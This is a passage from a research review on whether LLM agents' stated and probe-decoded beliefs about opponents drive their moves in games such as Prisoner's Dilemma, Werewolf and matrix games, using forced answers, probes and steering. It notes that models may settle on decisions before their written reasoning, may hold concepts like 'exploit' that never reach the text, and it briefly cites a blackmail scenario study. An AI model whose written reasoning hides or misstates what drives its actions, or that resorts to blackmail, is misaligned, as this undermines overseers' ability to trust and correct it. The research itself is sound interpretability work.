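When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller seems to have lost 0.044. The seller's loss could be chance, but the buyer's gain is harder to explain that way. Informed agents described the other side's priorities accurately in their reasoning, often early on, so the sellers hadn't misunderstood what the buyers wanted.

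Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with what the agent had written about its counterpart. Sellers tended to offer what they believed the buyer wanted, usually without getting anything they valued in return. Buyers tended to hold back what they believed the seller wanted. A general tendency to accommodate the other side can't explain the difference, because the same model played both roles. The model may have associated buyers and sellers with different behavior.

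The sellers' beliefs and offers were connected, but not in the way that a best-response score assumes. A seller who learns that the buyer wants a longer warranty could charge more for it, but these sellers were more likely to include it for free. If an experimenter edited such a seller's belief, the seller's offers might follow the edit closely while its results got no better.

### A large improvement with an unknown cause

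In the hidden-role game Werewolf, agents got much better results with an external opponent model, but its content may not have been the reason. Three of the nine players are secretly werewolves, who kill players at night. The others try to identify the werewolves and vote them out. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a separate program track how likely each player was to have each role and put these probabilities into the agents' prompts.

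In 200 pairs of games with matched random seeds, the good side won 39.0% of games with the beliefs and 20.5% without them. Luck alone would very rarely produce a difference that large. The good side also made fewer irreversible mistakes with the witch's poison, which can kill another player.

But the agents' actions matched those recommended in the beliefs only about 21% of the time. With up to eight other players to choose from, even random choices would match fairly often. The researchers also gave the beliefs to only one side at a time. The good side benefited more when only the werewolves had them than when only the good players did. This is hard to explain if the beliefs work by helping whoever reads them.

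The comparison games may also have contributed to the difference. Their prompts kept the instructions about using beliefs but left out the beliefs. Agents might play worse with such a prompt than with one written for a game without a belief tracker, which would make the beliefs look more useful than they were.

Gao and colleagues therefore describe the improvement as an association and do not say what caused it. Giving the agents role probabilities from another game, a test similar to shuffling the beliefs in hide-and-seek, would help show whether the content of the probabilities mattered.

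## Is the move already settled before the opponent model is written?

Editing a stated belief can fail to change a move because the agent settled on the move before it wrote the belief. This is a particular risk with reasoning models, which often write hundreds of words of reasoning before the visible answer, where the scaffold asks them to describe the opponent.

Two studies from late 2026 measured when a model's move settles during its reasoning. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model's move settled only at the very end, after its view of the opponent had stopped changing. In a small maze, a model's next step settled about halfway through.

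### Asking for the move after every sentence

Both groups of researchers cut the agent's reasoning short and forced an answer:

1. Let the agent reason and move as usual, and save the text.
2. Cut the text off after an early sentence, close the reasoning, and ask for the move straight away.
3. Read the probability that the agent gives to each possible answer.
4. Cut the text off a little later and ask again, and so on to the end.

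To track a belief, they ask a different question, such as what type of player the opponent is, in a separate copy of the same text.

A forced answer shows what the agent would do if it had to answer at that point, which may differ from a decision it has already made. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. When it should have stayed silent, the model spoke up 23% of the time if it reasoned first and 99% of the time if it had to answer without reasoning. Its immediate answers were therefore poor predictors of what it would decide after reasoning.

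A correct early answer can also be unstable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models doing arithmetic could often give the correct answer straight from the prompt, gave it less often partway through their reasoning, and settled on it only near the end.

### Beliefs settle first in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from 2025. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other nothing. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round, but it didn't name the game or the opponent's strategy.

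The agent played 50 games against each of five kinds of opponent. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. Tit-for-tat started by cooperating and then copied the agent's previous move. The grim opponent cooperated until the agent first defected, then defected for the rest of the game.

The agent can't influence the first three, so defecting is always best against them. Against tit-for-tat, the 70% chance of another round makes cooperation worth more:

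- Always cooperating: 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 points on average
- Always defecting: 5 + 0.7 × 1 / (1 − 0.7) = 7.3 points on average

The same calculation applies to the grim opponent until the agent first defects, after which defecting is best. The agent therefore needs to recognise tit-for-tat, or a grim opponent that is still cooperating, but confusing the other three with each other does not lower its payoff.

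After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers asked the agent for the opponent's type and its own move. The table shows how far through the reasoning the agent's belief about the opponent typically settled, how often it identified the opponent correctly at the end, and how likely it was to choose the best move before and after reasoning.

| Opponent | Belief settles | Correct type at end | Best move, before | Best move, after |
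|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 29% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Always cooperates | 40% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Random | 67% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim | 82% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 88% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The move settled at a median of 98% of the way through the reasoning. In one round against the opponent that always cooperates, the agent repeated the prompt for its first ten sentences, then noticed the steady cooperation. It reread the history several times, and its belief about the opponent settled around sentence 34. About five sentences later, the probability of defecting rose sharply and stayed high.

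### Does the belief lead the move or only precede it?

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested whether changes in the belief predict later changes in the move. They used what economists call a Granger test, fitting two regressions to the forced answers. One predicts each change in the move from earlier changes in both the belief and the move, and the other predicts each change in the belief from the same earlier changes.

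For every opponent and every delay tested, belief changes predicted later move changes better than the reverse. The difference between the two effects was 0.168 standard deviations for the opponent that always cooperates, 0.126 for the one that always defects, 0.084 for tit-for-tat, 0.049 for the random opponent and 0.032 for the grim one. Beliefs predicted the coming move better when the opponent was easy to identify.

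This could happen even if the belief had no influence on the move. Suppose the agent always copies out the history before working through the payoffs. The history is enough to identify the opponent, so the belief settles early. The payoffs make defection look attractive against any opponent, so the move settles later. The change in belief would then help predict the change in move, although the agent would have defected whatever it believed. The prompt also encouraged this order by instructing the agent to think about "what your opponent is likely to do" before its own action.

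Because the researchers asked about the opponent in separate queries, the forced answers themselves can't have influenced the move.

The researchers also deleted one sentence of the text at a time, kept all the later sentences, and measured how much the deletion changed the model's predictions of the words in those sentences. They counted two sentences as linked if the effect was at least eight times the average for sentences that far apart. In the round described above, deleting the sentence that first noted the opponent's steady cooperation changed the model's predictions of the later sentences in which the agent settled on its belief. The agent's reasoning about its opponent therefore built on what it had already written.

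However, this test measures only an effect on words, so it doesn't show whether the agent would still have defected without the sentence. In the diagram of links for that round, the sentences about the opponent form a dense cluster, while the researchers describe the chain of sentences leading to the action as developing "independently". That is only one round, but it gives little support to the idea that the belief produced the move.

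### Good moves without the right belief

Against the random opponent, the agent named the correct type only 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five types. Yet it chose the best move with a probability of 0.87. Tirapongprasert and colleagues explain that the agent tends to defect when it is unsure, and that defecting happens to be the best move against a random player. The results were similar against the grim opponent, where the agent named the correct type 21% of the time and chose the best move with a probability of 0.88.

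The agent's move probabilities before reasoning suggest that this tendency may explain much of its play. At that point, its probability of cooperating was about 0.7 against every opponent for which the best move is always the same. Reasoning raised the probability of defecting by 56 percentage points against the opponent that always cooperates, 59 points against the one that always defects, and 55 points against the random one. These increases are almost equal, although the agent usually recognised the first two opponents and rarely recognised the third.

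Wrong beliefs could also have produced some of these moves. An agent that mistakes a random player for one that always defects has a good reason to defect. An experiment would have to change the agent's belief to distinguish this explanation from a general preference for defection.

Reasoning made the agent play worse only against tit-for-tat, where it lowered the probability of cooperating, the best move, from 0.71 to 0.35. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the agent ended with the wrong opponent type, it had given the right one earlier in the same reasoning. Mistakes became more common over the course of the games. The average probability of the correct type fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

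The agent's own moves may cause part of this decline. When the agent defects, tit-for-tat defects in reply, and after ten rounds of mutual defection the visible history matches a game against an opponent that always defects. The agent's earlier moves can therefore lead it to the wrong belief, so a link between beliefs and moves across rounds may exist partly because the moves influence the beliefs.

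### A move that settles halfway

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied a task with no other player. In a 9-by-9 grid, gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step and moved left, right, up or down. Its beliefs were about walls, the key and the door.

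The researchers forced an answer at 98,310 points in the reasoning behind 1,276 moves. They counted a move as settled from the first point after which the agent's preferred direction never changed. The median move was settled 49% of the way through the reasoning text. Before that, the preferred direction had changed six times on average.

In 753 cases, the text also had an identifiable sentence in which the agent announced its final choice. The forced answer had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). But only 37% of moves settled before the text had mentioned any direction as a possible move.

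A forced answer might reflect whichever option the text is about to mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) found this problem with probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. In one puzzle task, just before the text named a wrong option, a probe identified that option 97% of the time. It identified the model's eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. The problem isn't universal, since with another model and other questions, the eventual answer was easier to read than the next option mentioned.

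Okcu and colleagues checked for something similar by looking only at text before the first mention of a candidate move. The probability of the eventual move still rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, which can't be explained by repeating a direction from the text.

For 46 of the moves, they also asked the agent six questions after each sentence: whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred direction changed 682 times, and at least one of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases (2.1%). The agent switched from a good direction to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. In three other cases, it walked into a wall even though it had correctly answered that the way was blocked.

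These results show that the agent often changed its mind for reasons that the six answers didn't capture, but they are weaker evidence that beliefs don't matter. The whole grid was visible, so the agent rarely had a reason to change its answers, and none of the questions was about which route was shorter. An agent in a game has to infer its opponent's type from past moves, so its beliefs have more room to change. Even in the grid, adding the answers to a forecast of whether the preferred direction was about to get worse raised the forecast's score from 0.273 to 0.334, compared with 0.066 for guessing.

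### Inserting a sentence and swapping the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues then added a sentence at 240 points in the reasoning. In it, the agent appears to look at the grid again and conclude that its second choice is the correct move. They forced an answer immediately after the added sentence. The table covers the 201 cases in which the inserted move differed from the one the agent eventually made.

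| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred direction in only 9.6% of cases, so adding text alone doesn't explain the result. A sentence supporting the agent's first choice raised that choice's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

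Even when the agent was at least 95% sure, one sentence usually changed its answer. A move that had "settled" in this sense could therefore still have changed if the agent had written something different next.

The inserted sentences name an action and give no new belief about the grid, so the agent may only be repeating a word. We can't infer from their strong effect how an agent would respond to an edited belief, because it would then have to work out the move itself.

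The agent also had no chance to reject the suggestion, because it had to answer at once. In the blackmail scenario, where Macar and colleagues let the models continue, the models often ignored or soon overrode handwritten sentences.

In another test, Okcu and colleagues took 396 pairs of decisions that had led to different moves and combined the prompt from one with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from the other. On average, the agent gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. Telling the agent to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its forced answer in only 5.8% of cases.

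The reasoning text therefore influenced the answer strongly even when it contradicted a grid that the agent could see. The transplanted text can contain a description of the other position, a plan and the name of a move, so the test can't show which of these mattered. The result of 0.60 or more for the shortest transplanted pieces is surprisingly high, because in ordinary runs the agent gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of its reasoning. The pairs may have included many moves that the model favoured from the start. It had a strong early preference for going right, for example.

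### Why the settling points differ

The move settles 98% of the way through the reasoning in one study and 49% in the other, but these results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies define settling differently. Tirapongprasert and colleagues count an answer as settled when its probability no longer departs from its final value. Okcu and colleagues require only that the most likely move stays the same. Suppose the probability of defecting is 0.55 a quarter of the way through, then 0.70, 0.85 and finally 0.95. Defection is the most likely move from the first of these points onwards, but its probability keeps changing until the end.

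Stricter definitions of when a move is settled give later times. When Okcu and colleagues required the probability of the eventual move to stay above 0.8, the median rose from 49% to 65% of the way through the reasoning. Ignoring brief changes of answer gives earlier times. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B kept the same forced answer throughout its reasoning on 59% of multiple-choice questions, or 67% when counting only changes that lasted for several sentences.

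How early the answer is settled also depends on the model. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) identifies the sentence that most raised a model's confidence in its answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the maze model, that sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. For a Gemma 4 model, it came 13% to 23% of the way through.

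The task is another likely cause. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer stayed the same throughout in 98% of cases when the model had to choose a software tool, but in only 19% of cases when it solved mathematics problems with numerical answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two large reasoning models had often settled on an answer from the start when a question mainly required recall, but formed it gradually on harder science questions. Choosing a move against an unknown opponent may be more like the harder science questions, because the agent has to combine the history with the payoffs.

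Neither group applied its definition to the other's data, so nobody knows how much of the gap between 49% and 98% comes from the definition, the model or the task.

### When the reasoning comes before the belief field

In both studies, the move had normally settled by the end of the reasoning text, which is important for scaffolds. In the maze, the last forced answer matched the agent's actual move in all 1,276 decisions.

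Suppose a scaffold asks a reasoning model to write down the opponent's likely next move and then its own action. The model reasons privately about both before it writes either, so it may choose its move first and then write a prediction that fits it.

Other agents sometimes lean towards an action before they write anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that decide whether to call a software tool. A simple probe could predict the decision from activations before the first word of reasoning, with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision changed the model's choice in up to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. In *Why2Speak*, by contrast, the choice to speak or stay silent became readable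 only during the reasoning, except in a version of the model trained to answer directly.

An edit to the belief field therefore tests only the last part of the process. If the agent plays the same move after the edit, the field had little influence at that stage, but the agent's private reasoning about its opponent may already have determined the move.

The visible answer can still change a decision. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, altered the conclusions of private reasoning texts and had models answer either immediately or after a visible explanation. For the 14-billion-parameter model that played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two answers differed on about 29% of hard science questions and 7% of easier factual ones. A belief field might have a similar influence when the private reasoning contains a contradiction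 or leaves the decision close.

Researchers can test whether the move is already settled by making the agent choose one just before it writes the belief field and again just after. If the two moves are almost always the same, the field probably has little effect on the choice. Researchers can also reverse the order. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) does this by comparing models that reason before a decision with models that decide first and explain afterwards. With a reasoning model, though, moving the field below the action isn't enough, because the private reasoning still comes before both.

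To test the whole process, researchers need to intervene before the move settles, by editing what the agent writes about its opponent in its private reasoning. The timing can make a large difference. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs if the changes came after the point where confidence had jumped, but in only 61% if they came before. The private reasoning of closed models can't be edited by users, so researchers can instead get a forecast in one call and put an edited version in the prompt of the next, where the agent reads it before it starts to reason.

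## Do models know more about their opponents than they write?

An agent may have information about its opponent that it never writes down. If its moves depend on that information, a researcher who edits only the text will miss it. Researchers have looked for such information in the activations of three open models, and they usually recovered facts about the opponent more accurately from the activations than from the models' own answers. Changing the activations only weakly affected the models' moves, though this may be partly because of how the researchers made the changes.

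### How probes and steering work

As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. Nobody chose what these numbers mean in advance, so researchers train a *probe* to find information in them. They run the model on many games in which they already know, for example, how often the opponent plays A, and record the activations. They then adjust the probe's weights until its predictions match the known values, and test it on new games.

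A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With only three activations of 2, −1 and 3, and weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the total is:

(0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × −1) + (−0.1 × 3) = 0.5

A standard formula turns this total into a probability: 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62. An *internal belief* is information about the opponent that a probe can recover in this way, whether or not the model uses it.

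In *steering*, the researcher adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations while the model is running and observes the model's move. Suppose the vector is twice the probe's weights, which gives 1, 0.4 and −0.2. The activations become 3, −0.6 and 2.8, and the probe's estimate rises from 0.62 to 0.75. But the move may not change, because the probe isn't part of the model.

### Decoded beliefs against stated beliefs

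In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu used both methods on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which came out in 2024 and 2025. The models played three kinds of game:

- Repeated matrix games. Two players choose between A and B in every round. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the agent has to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds.
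- A larger version of Kuhn poker. Three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among the remaining players wins.
- The Chameleon. Four players see a list of 16 words, and all but one of them, the chameleon, know which word is the secret one. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

The researchers told the agents to answer with only their move, so the agents wrote no opponent model before choosing. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. To get a stated belief, they gave the model the same game in a separate query and asked about the opponent.

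The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. These covered the opponent's probability of playing A, an opponent's card, the chameleon's identity, and the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Some stated beliefs were barely better than always giving the most common answer.

The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the stated beliefs were more accurate. The researchers considered an ordinary linear probe unsuitable for so many unordered words, so they measured how closely the activations lined up with the model's numerical representation of each word. This cruder method could easily have missed information that the model used when it answered.

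The other four comparisons give the probes an advantage. In the matrix games, the researchers trained and tuned each probe on 80% of 4,000 games with known answers, while the model had to state its belief without this training. If a model always overstated the chance of A by 10 percentage points, training would correct this error in the probe but not in the stated belief. Correcting both with the same games would be fairer.

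The three models also had to state their beliefs without reasoning first. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated much more accurate beliefs in almost all the games when they could reason before answering. Outside researchers can't read these two models' activations, so we don't know whether the activations contain even more accurate information.

### Did the probe work out the answer itself?

A probe can find an answer that the model never worked out, because the probe itself can compute the answer from information in the model's activations. To test for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a second linear predictor directly on the facts in the prompt, including the payoffs and all the past moves, without using Llama 3.1 70B.

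This predictor estimated the opponent's probability of playing A almost as well as the probe did, because counting past moves is enough. Finding that probability in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model had estimated it.

The predictor did no better than chance on two harder questions, while the probe did well above chance. One was the Nash equilibrium. The other was the opponent's type. The prompt described two possible opponents, and the agent had to infer which one it faced. No weighted sum of the facts in the prompt can answer these questions, so the model must have combined the facts in a more complex way. The model may still not have worked out the opponent's type. Its activations contain many combinations of the facts in the prompt, and the probe may have built the answer from ones that the model computed for another purpose.

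The decoded beliefs also became less accurate as the inference got harder. When the two possible opponents behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, where guessing would give 50%. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so the linear probe probably wasn't missing an answer stored in a form it couldn't read.

Long games caused problems too. Suppose one possible opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other 63% of the time, and the agent starts with no idea which it faces. After seeing a single A, it should lower the probability of the first opponent from 50% to 31%:

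0.28 / (0.28 + 0.63) = 0.31

In the early rounds, the decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount. Later they changed too little, and by round 10 the correlation between the actual changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. The changes in the stated beliefs were less accurate at the start and also got worse.

A separate study, Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found that Llama 3.1 70B's stated beliefs make little use of an opponent's actions in poker. It compared 1,084 stated beliefs with two calculations, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The beliefs were slightly closer to the cards-only calculation. This supports the finding that the model's answers are poor, but the study did not test whether the model's activations contained anything better.

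### Pushing the model towards a belief

To test whether the decoded beliefs affect moves, Sobotka and colleagues used the probe's weights as a steering vector. In poker, for example, they pushed the model towards the belief that an opponent held a stronger card. They counted the steering as successful if it brought the model's move probabilities closer to those it produced when the opponent did hold such a card and bet accordingly.

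In the matrix games, steering succeeded in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. With gpt-oss 20B in poker, the rate was only about 50%. Steering would reach 70% if it worked in 40% of trials and pushed in a random direction in the rest (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). A trial counted as a success if the probabilities moved in the intended direction, however slightly, so even successful steering may have changed them very little.

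Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models' internal beliefs can affect their moves but that the models underuse them. However, the weights that best detect a belief may be poorly suited to changing it. Suppose one activation is 1 higher when the opponent is friendly, and that both it and a second activation rise equally with the length of the game. A probe can detect friendliness best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the effect of length. Steering with those weights raises the first activation and lowers the second. But the second doesn't depend on friendliness, so half of the change is irrelevant and may disturb something else.

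Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this problem in three models of about 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the best detector with the *mean difference*, the average activations for one kind of text minus the average for the other. They also tried vectors between the two, and made every vector disturb unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detector was never the best steering vector at the main layer they tested, and vectors closer to the mean difference steered better. They calculated their detectors with a formula instead of training them, so the size of the effect might differ for the probes in the game study.

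Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, restricted probes to the directions in which a model's output is most sensitive to change. Across four models and 50 concepts, these probes were 17% to 118% better at steering than ordinary probes, depending on the model, and only 3% less accurate at detection. Steering with an ordinary probe can therefore seriously understate how much a model's activations influence its output.

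Choosing another vector doesn't always help, though. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that perfectly distinguished questions to Gemma 2 2B about real things from questions about invented ones. Yet when they steered with the mean difference, the model refused fewer questions about invented things and made up more answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes small tests of seven ways to choose a vector, including the probe's weights and the mean difference. None consistently changed how often the model succeeded.

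*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about cause and effect. When the evidence contradicted common sense, the models' activations matched the answer that the evidence supported, but their yes-or-no answers often did not. The direction in the activations that revealed the right answer could not be used as a switch to correct the output.

### Would acting on the decoded belief pay?

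Sobotka and colleagues have another argument, which doesn't depend on steering. They calculated that a program that always played the best response to the decoded belief would have earned higher payoffs than the open models in about 95% of 1,000 matrix games. They report that the models also often failed to best-respond to the beliefs they stated.

The researchers compared the best response with the probabilities that a model gave to each move, so the 95% figure is not the share of games in which the models chose the wrong move. In the earlier game, with a 60% chance of cooperation, A is worth 3.6 points and B is worth 2. An agent that plays A 95% of the time can expect 0.95 × 3.6 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.52 points. Always playing A would give it 3.6, so this game would count as an improvement even though the agent nearly always makes the right move.

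In a game with two moves, the best response to the decoded belief scores higher than the model's own play whenever it is the better move and the model gives the other move any probability. In about half of the games, the belief doesn't need to be accurate to pick the better move, because one move is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew each payoff at random between 0 and 10, which gives a 50% chance of such a game. The paper's example prompt is one, since A yields 4.2 or 4.4 points and B yields 9.6 or 7.9. The average number of points gained is therefore a better guide to how badly the models play than the share of games with any gain.

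Random payoffs could also explain some of the weak effect of steering. If the researchers steered the models in games like these, a perfect player would have had no reason to change its move in half of the games.

The newer GPT-5.4 mini did much better. Best-responding to its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-move games. In most of the others, it either already put nearly all its probability on the move its belief supported or held a belief that favored the wrong move. In three-move games, the share it could have improved this way rose to 28.1%. The increase suggests that good results in the simplest games may not carry over to slightly larger ones, although having more moves also gives an agent more ways to miss the best one.

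### A preference for the letter A

Llama 3.1 70B also favoured the label A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but it gave B much lower probabilities when B was the best response, even if the decoded belief clearly favoured B. The researchers first described this as a preference for whichever move came first in the prompt, but the model still favoured A when they listed B first.

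This bias has nothing to do with the opponent, and the decoded beliefs hardly changed when the researchers relabelled the moves. GPT-5.4 mini was biased towards B instead. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before they moved, mostly had no bias.

A strong preference for one label can also hide the effect of steering. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva found that the same amount of steering changes a model's output much less when the model already gives one answer a probability close to 100%. For example, steering that raises the probability of A from 50% to 60% would raise a probability of 95% to only 97%.

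### Writing the decoded belief into the prompt

In the experiment closest to a belief edit, Sobotka and colleagues took the belief about the opponent that the probe had decoded, wrote it into the prompt, and asked the model for its move again. They ran 2,000 matrix games, 2,000 hands of poker and 300 games of The Chameleon.

The models' move probabilities changed a lot, but their payoffs did not consistently rise or fall. In the matrix games, the written belief also weakened Llama's preference for A, and the model chose B more often when B was the best response.

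The researchers compared prompts with and without the decoded belief, so some of the change may come from the extra text itself. A weaker preference for A could also explain why payoffs did not reliably improve, because it raises them when B is the better move but may lower them when A is.

A written belief can strongly affect a model's moves even if the model normally chooses them without using such a belief. Consider a hypothetical agent in the earlier game, where A yields 6 or 0 and B always yields 2. Its partner has cooperated in only two of ten rounds, so B is the best response. With no written belief in the prompt, the agent compares the average payoffs, 3 for A and 2 for B, and chooses A in 95% of runs. A probe can still recover the 20% cooperation rate, because the history is in the activations. If a researcher then adds "the partner cooperates 20% of the time" to the prompt, the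 agent might choose A in only 40% of runs.

The sentence lowers the share of A by 55 points, but the agent did not use the cooperation rate in unaided play. It responds to the sentence because it can follow statements in its prompt. A strong effect from a written belief therefore doesn't show how the agent chooses when nobody supplies one.

Some direct evidence suggests that models can choose good moves without first identifying their opponent. In one test, Sobotka and colleagues described the two possible opponents only by their payoffs, so the agent had to work out how each would play. The probes were worst at identifying the opponent in this condition. Yet Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response to the true opponent 94% of the time and Qwen3 32B 86% of the time, more often than when the prompt described the opponents' strategies. The researchers suggest that the models may have chosen a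 move directly from the history and the payoffs. They also suggest that the longer descriptions in the other conditions may have misled the models.

The opponent's true beliefs did help GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek, but GPT-5.4 is a newer model and needed only a simple rule to use them. The models in the matrix games had to weigh a probability against four payoffs and answer with a single letter.

### What counts as a belief when a probe defines it

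Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can recover just before the move. They stress that the model may not use this estimate, and that philosophers and cognitive scientists mean something else by "belief".

A probe trained on true answers learns to predict those answers, even when the model has got them wrong. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B often mistook a tit-for-tat player for one that always defects. A probe trained on the opponents' true types might still detect signs of tit-for-tat in the activations when the model defected because of this mistake. The model would then seem to have ignored an accurate belief, although it had acted on the mistaken one.

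Sobotka and colleagues also trained probes to predict what the model would say about its opponent. In the matrix games, these answers were easier to decode than the truth about the opponent. The activations can therefore contain both an accurate estimate and the less accurate one that the model would report, and it isn't clear which, if either, affects the move.

The researchers consider the objection that their steering vector captured only part of what determines the move, and reply that this would make little difference to their argument. Every component of the model starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so an estimate that a linear probe can find is easily available to the model. If the model doesn't use that estimate, they say, it is failing to turn available information into good moves. They also found that the information was still present in the late layers, where the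 move takes shape, so the model hadn't lost it earlier.

This answer is reasonable if the claim is that the models waste information. It doesn't justify the stronger claim that internal beliefs only weakly influence moves, because a model could be acting on a belief about its opponent that the vector barely changed.

They are more cautious about another result. Across the matrix games, the decoded probability that the opponent would play A had a correlation of less than 0.15 with Llama's and Qwen's own probability of playing A. Even a perfect player would have a correlation near zero, because the payoffs changed from game to game, so that A was sometimes the best response to A and sometimes to B. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the models ignored their opponents.

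### Concepts that never reach the text

Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for ideas the model had not yet written in the Prisoner's Dilemma games where its move settled only at the end of its reasoning. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, they used a "Jacobian lens", which estimates which words each layer's activations are preparing the model to write. In one round against tit-for-tat, the lens produced the word "exploit" 605 tokens before the model first wrote it.

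Many words appeared in the lens but never in the text. This happened in 96.9% of rounds for a group of words that included "vulnerable", "naive" and "sucker", in 73.9% for words about exploitation, and in 70.6% for words about punishment, but in only 2.4% for words about reciprocity. Words about exploitation came up more often against exploitable players, such as the one that always cooperated, than against the one that always defected.

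These figures probably overstate how much the model left out. The researchers collected the top 20 words at every position in a long text, which gives each word many chances to appear. The model may also have expressed the same idea in other words, such as "take advantage of" instead of "exploit". The researchers didn't change any activations, so they can't tell whether the unwritten concepts affected the moves.

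Nobody appears to have repeated the steering and payoff experiments independently. Sobotka and colleagues repeated parts of their own work and still found the gap between decoded and stated beliefs when they presented the matrix games as business decisions. In most cases they also found it in full-precision versions of Qwen3 models and in versions without instruction training. A useful next step would be to repeat the steering with the mean difference or the improved probes, in games where the best move depends on the opponent.

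## Can training or design make the move follow from the stated belief?

Developers can try to make an agent's moves follow from its stated beliefs by having a program calculate each move from the belief, adding a step to the scaffold that turns beliefs into moves, or training the model until its moves agree with its stated beliefs. Only the program guarantees that the move will follow, and none of these methods guarantees that the belief is right.

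### Letting a program choose the move

In the earlier game, where A yields 6 or 0 and B always yields 2, a program can read the agent's stated probability, compare it with the threshold of 1/3 and play the move with the higher expected payoff. The agent's move then always follows from its stated belief, and any edit that takes the probability across the threshold changes the move.

Mistakes in the belief carry over to the move. Suppose the partner cooperates only 20% of the time but the agent writes 60%. The program then plays A, which is worth 1.2 points per round, 0.8 less than the agent would get by ignoring its forecast and cautiously playing B.

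Some evidence suggests that outside calculation would help anyway. In the matrix games, best responses to the decoded beliefs usually had higher payoffs than the models' own play. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that this held even when each model always played its most likely move, so randomness in the models' choices can't fully explain the gain. Xie and colleagues tried something similar in hide-and-seek. They trained a model to write forecasts of the opponent's moves and used a fixed rule to turn each forecast into a move. Against opponents that reason several steps deep, the average payoff rose from −9.4 to 0.3, which is about break-even.

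A program also can't detect why the agent wrote a belief. An agent that leans towards A can get that move by writing any probability above 1/3. The belief would then cause the move, but only as a code for a move the agent had already chosen. Training the agent on its payoffs could encourage this, because the reward would depend only on which side of the threshold the probability fell.

### Sampling one hypothesis about the opponent

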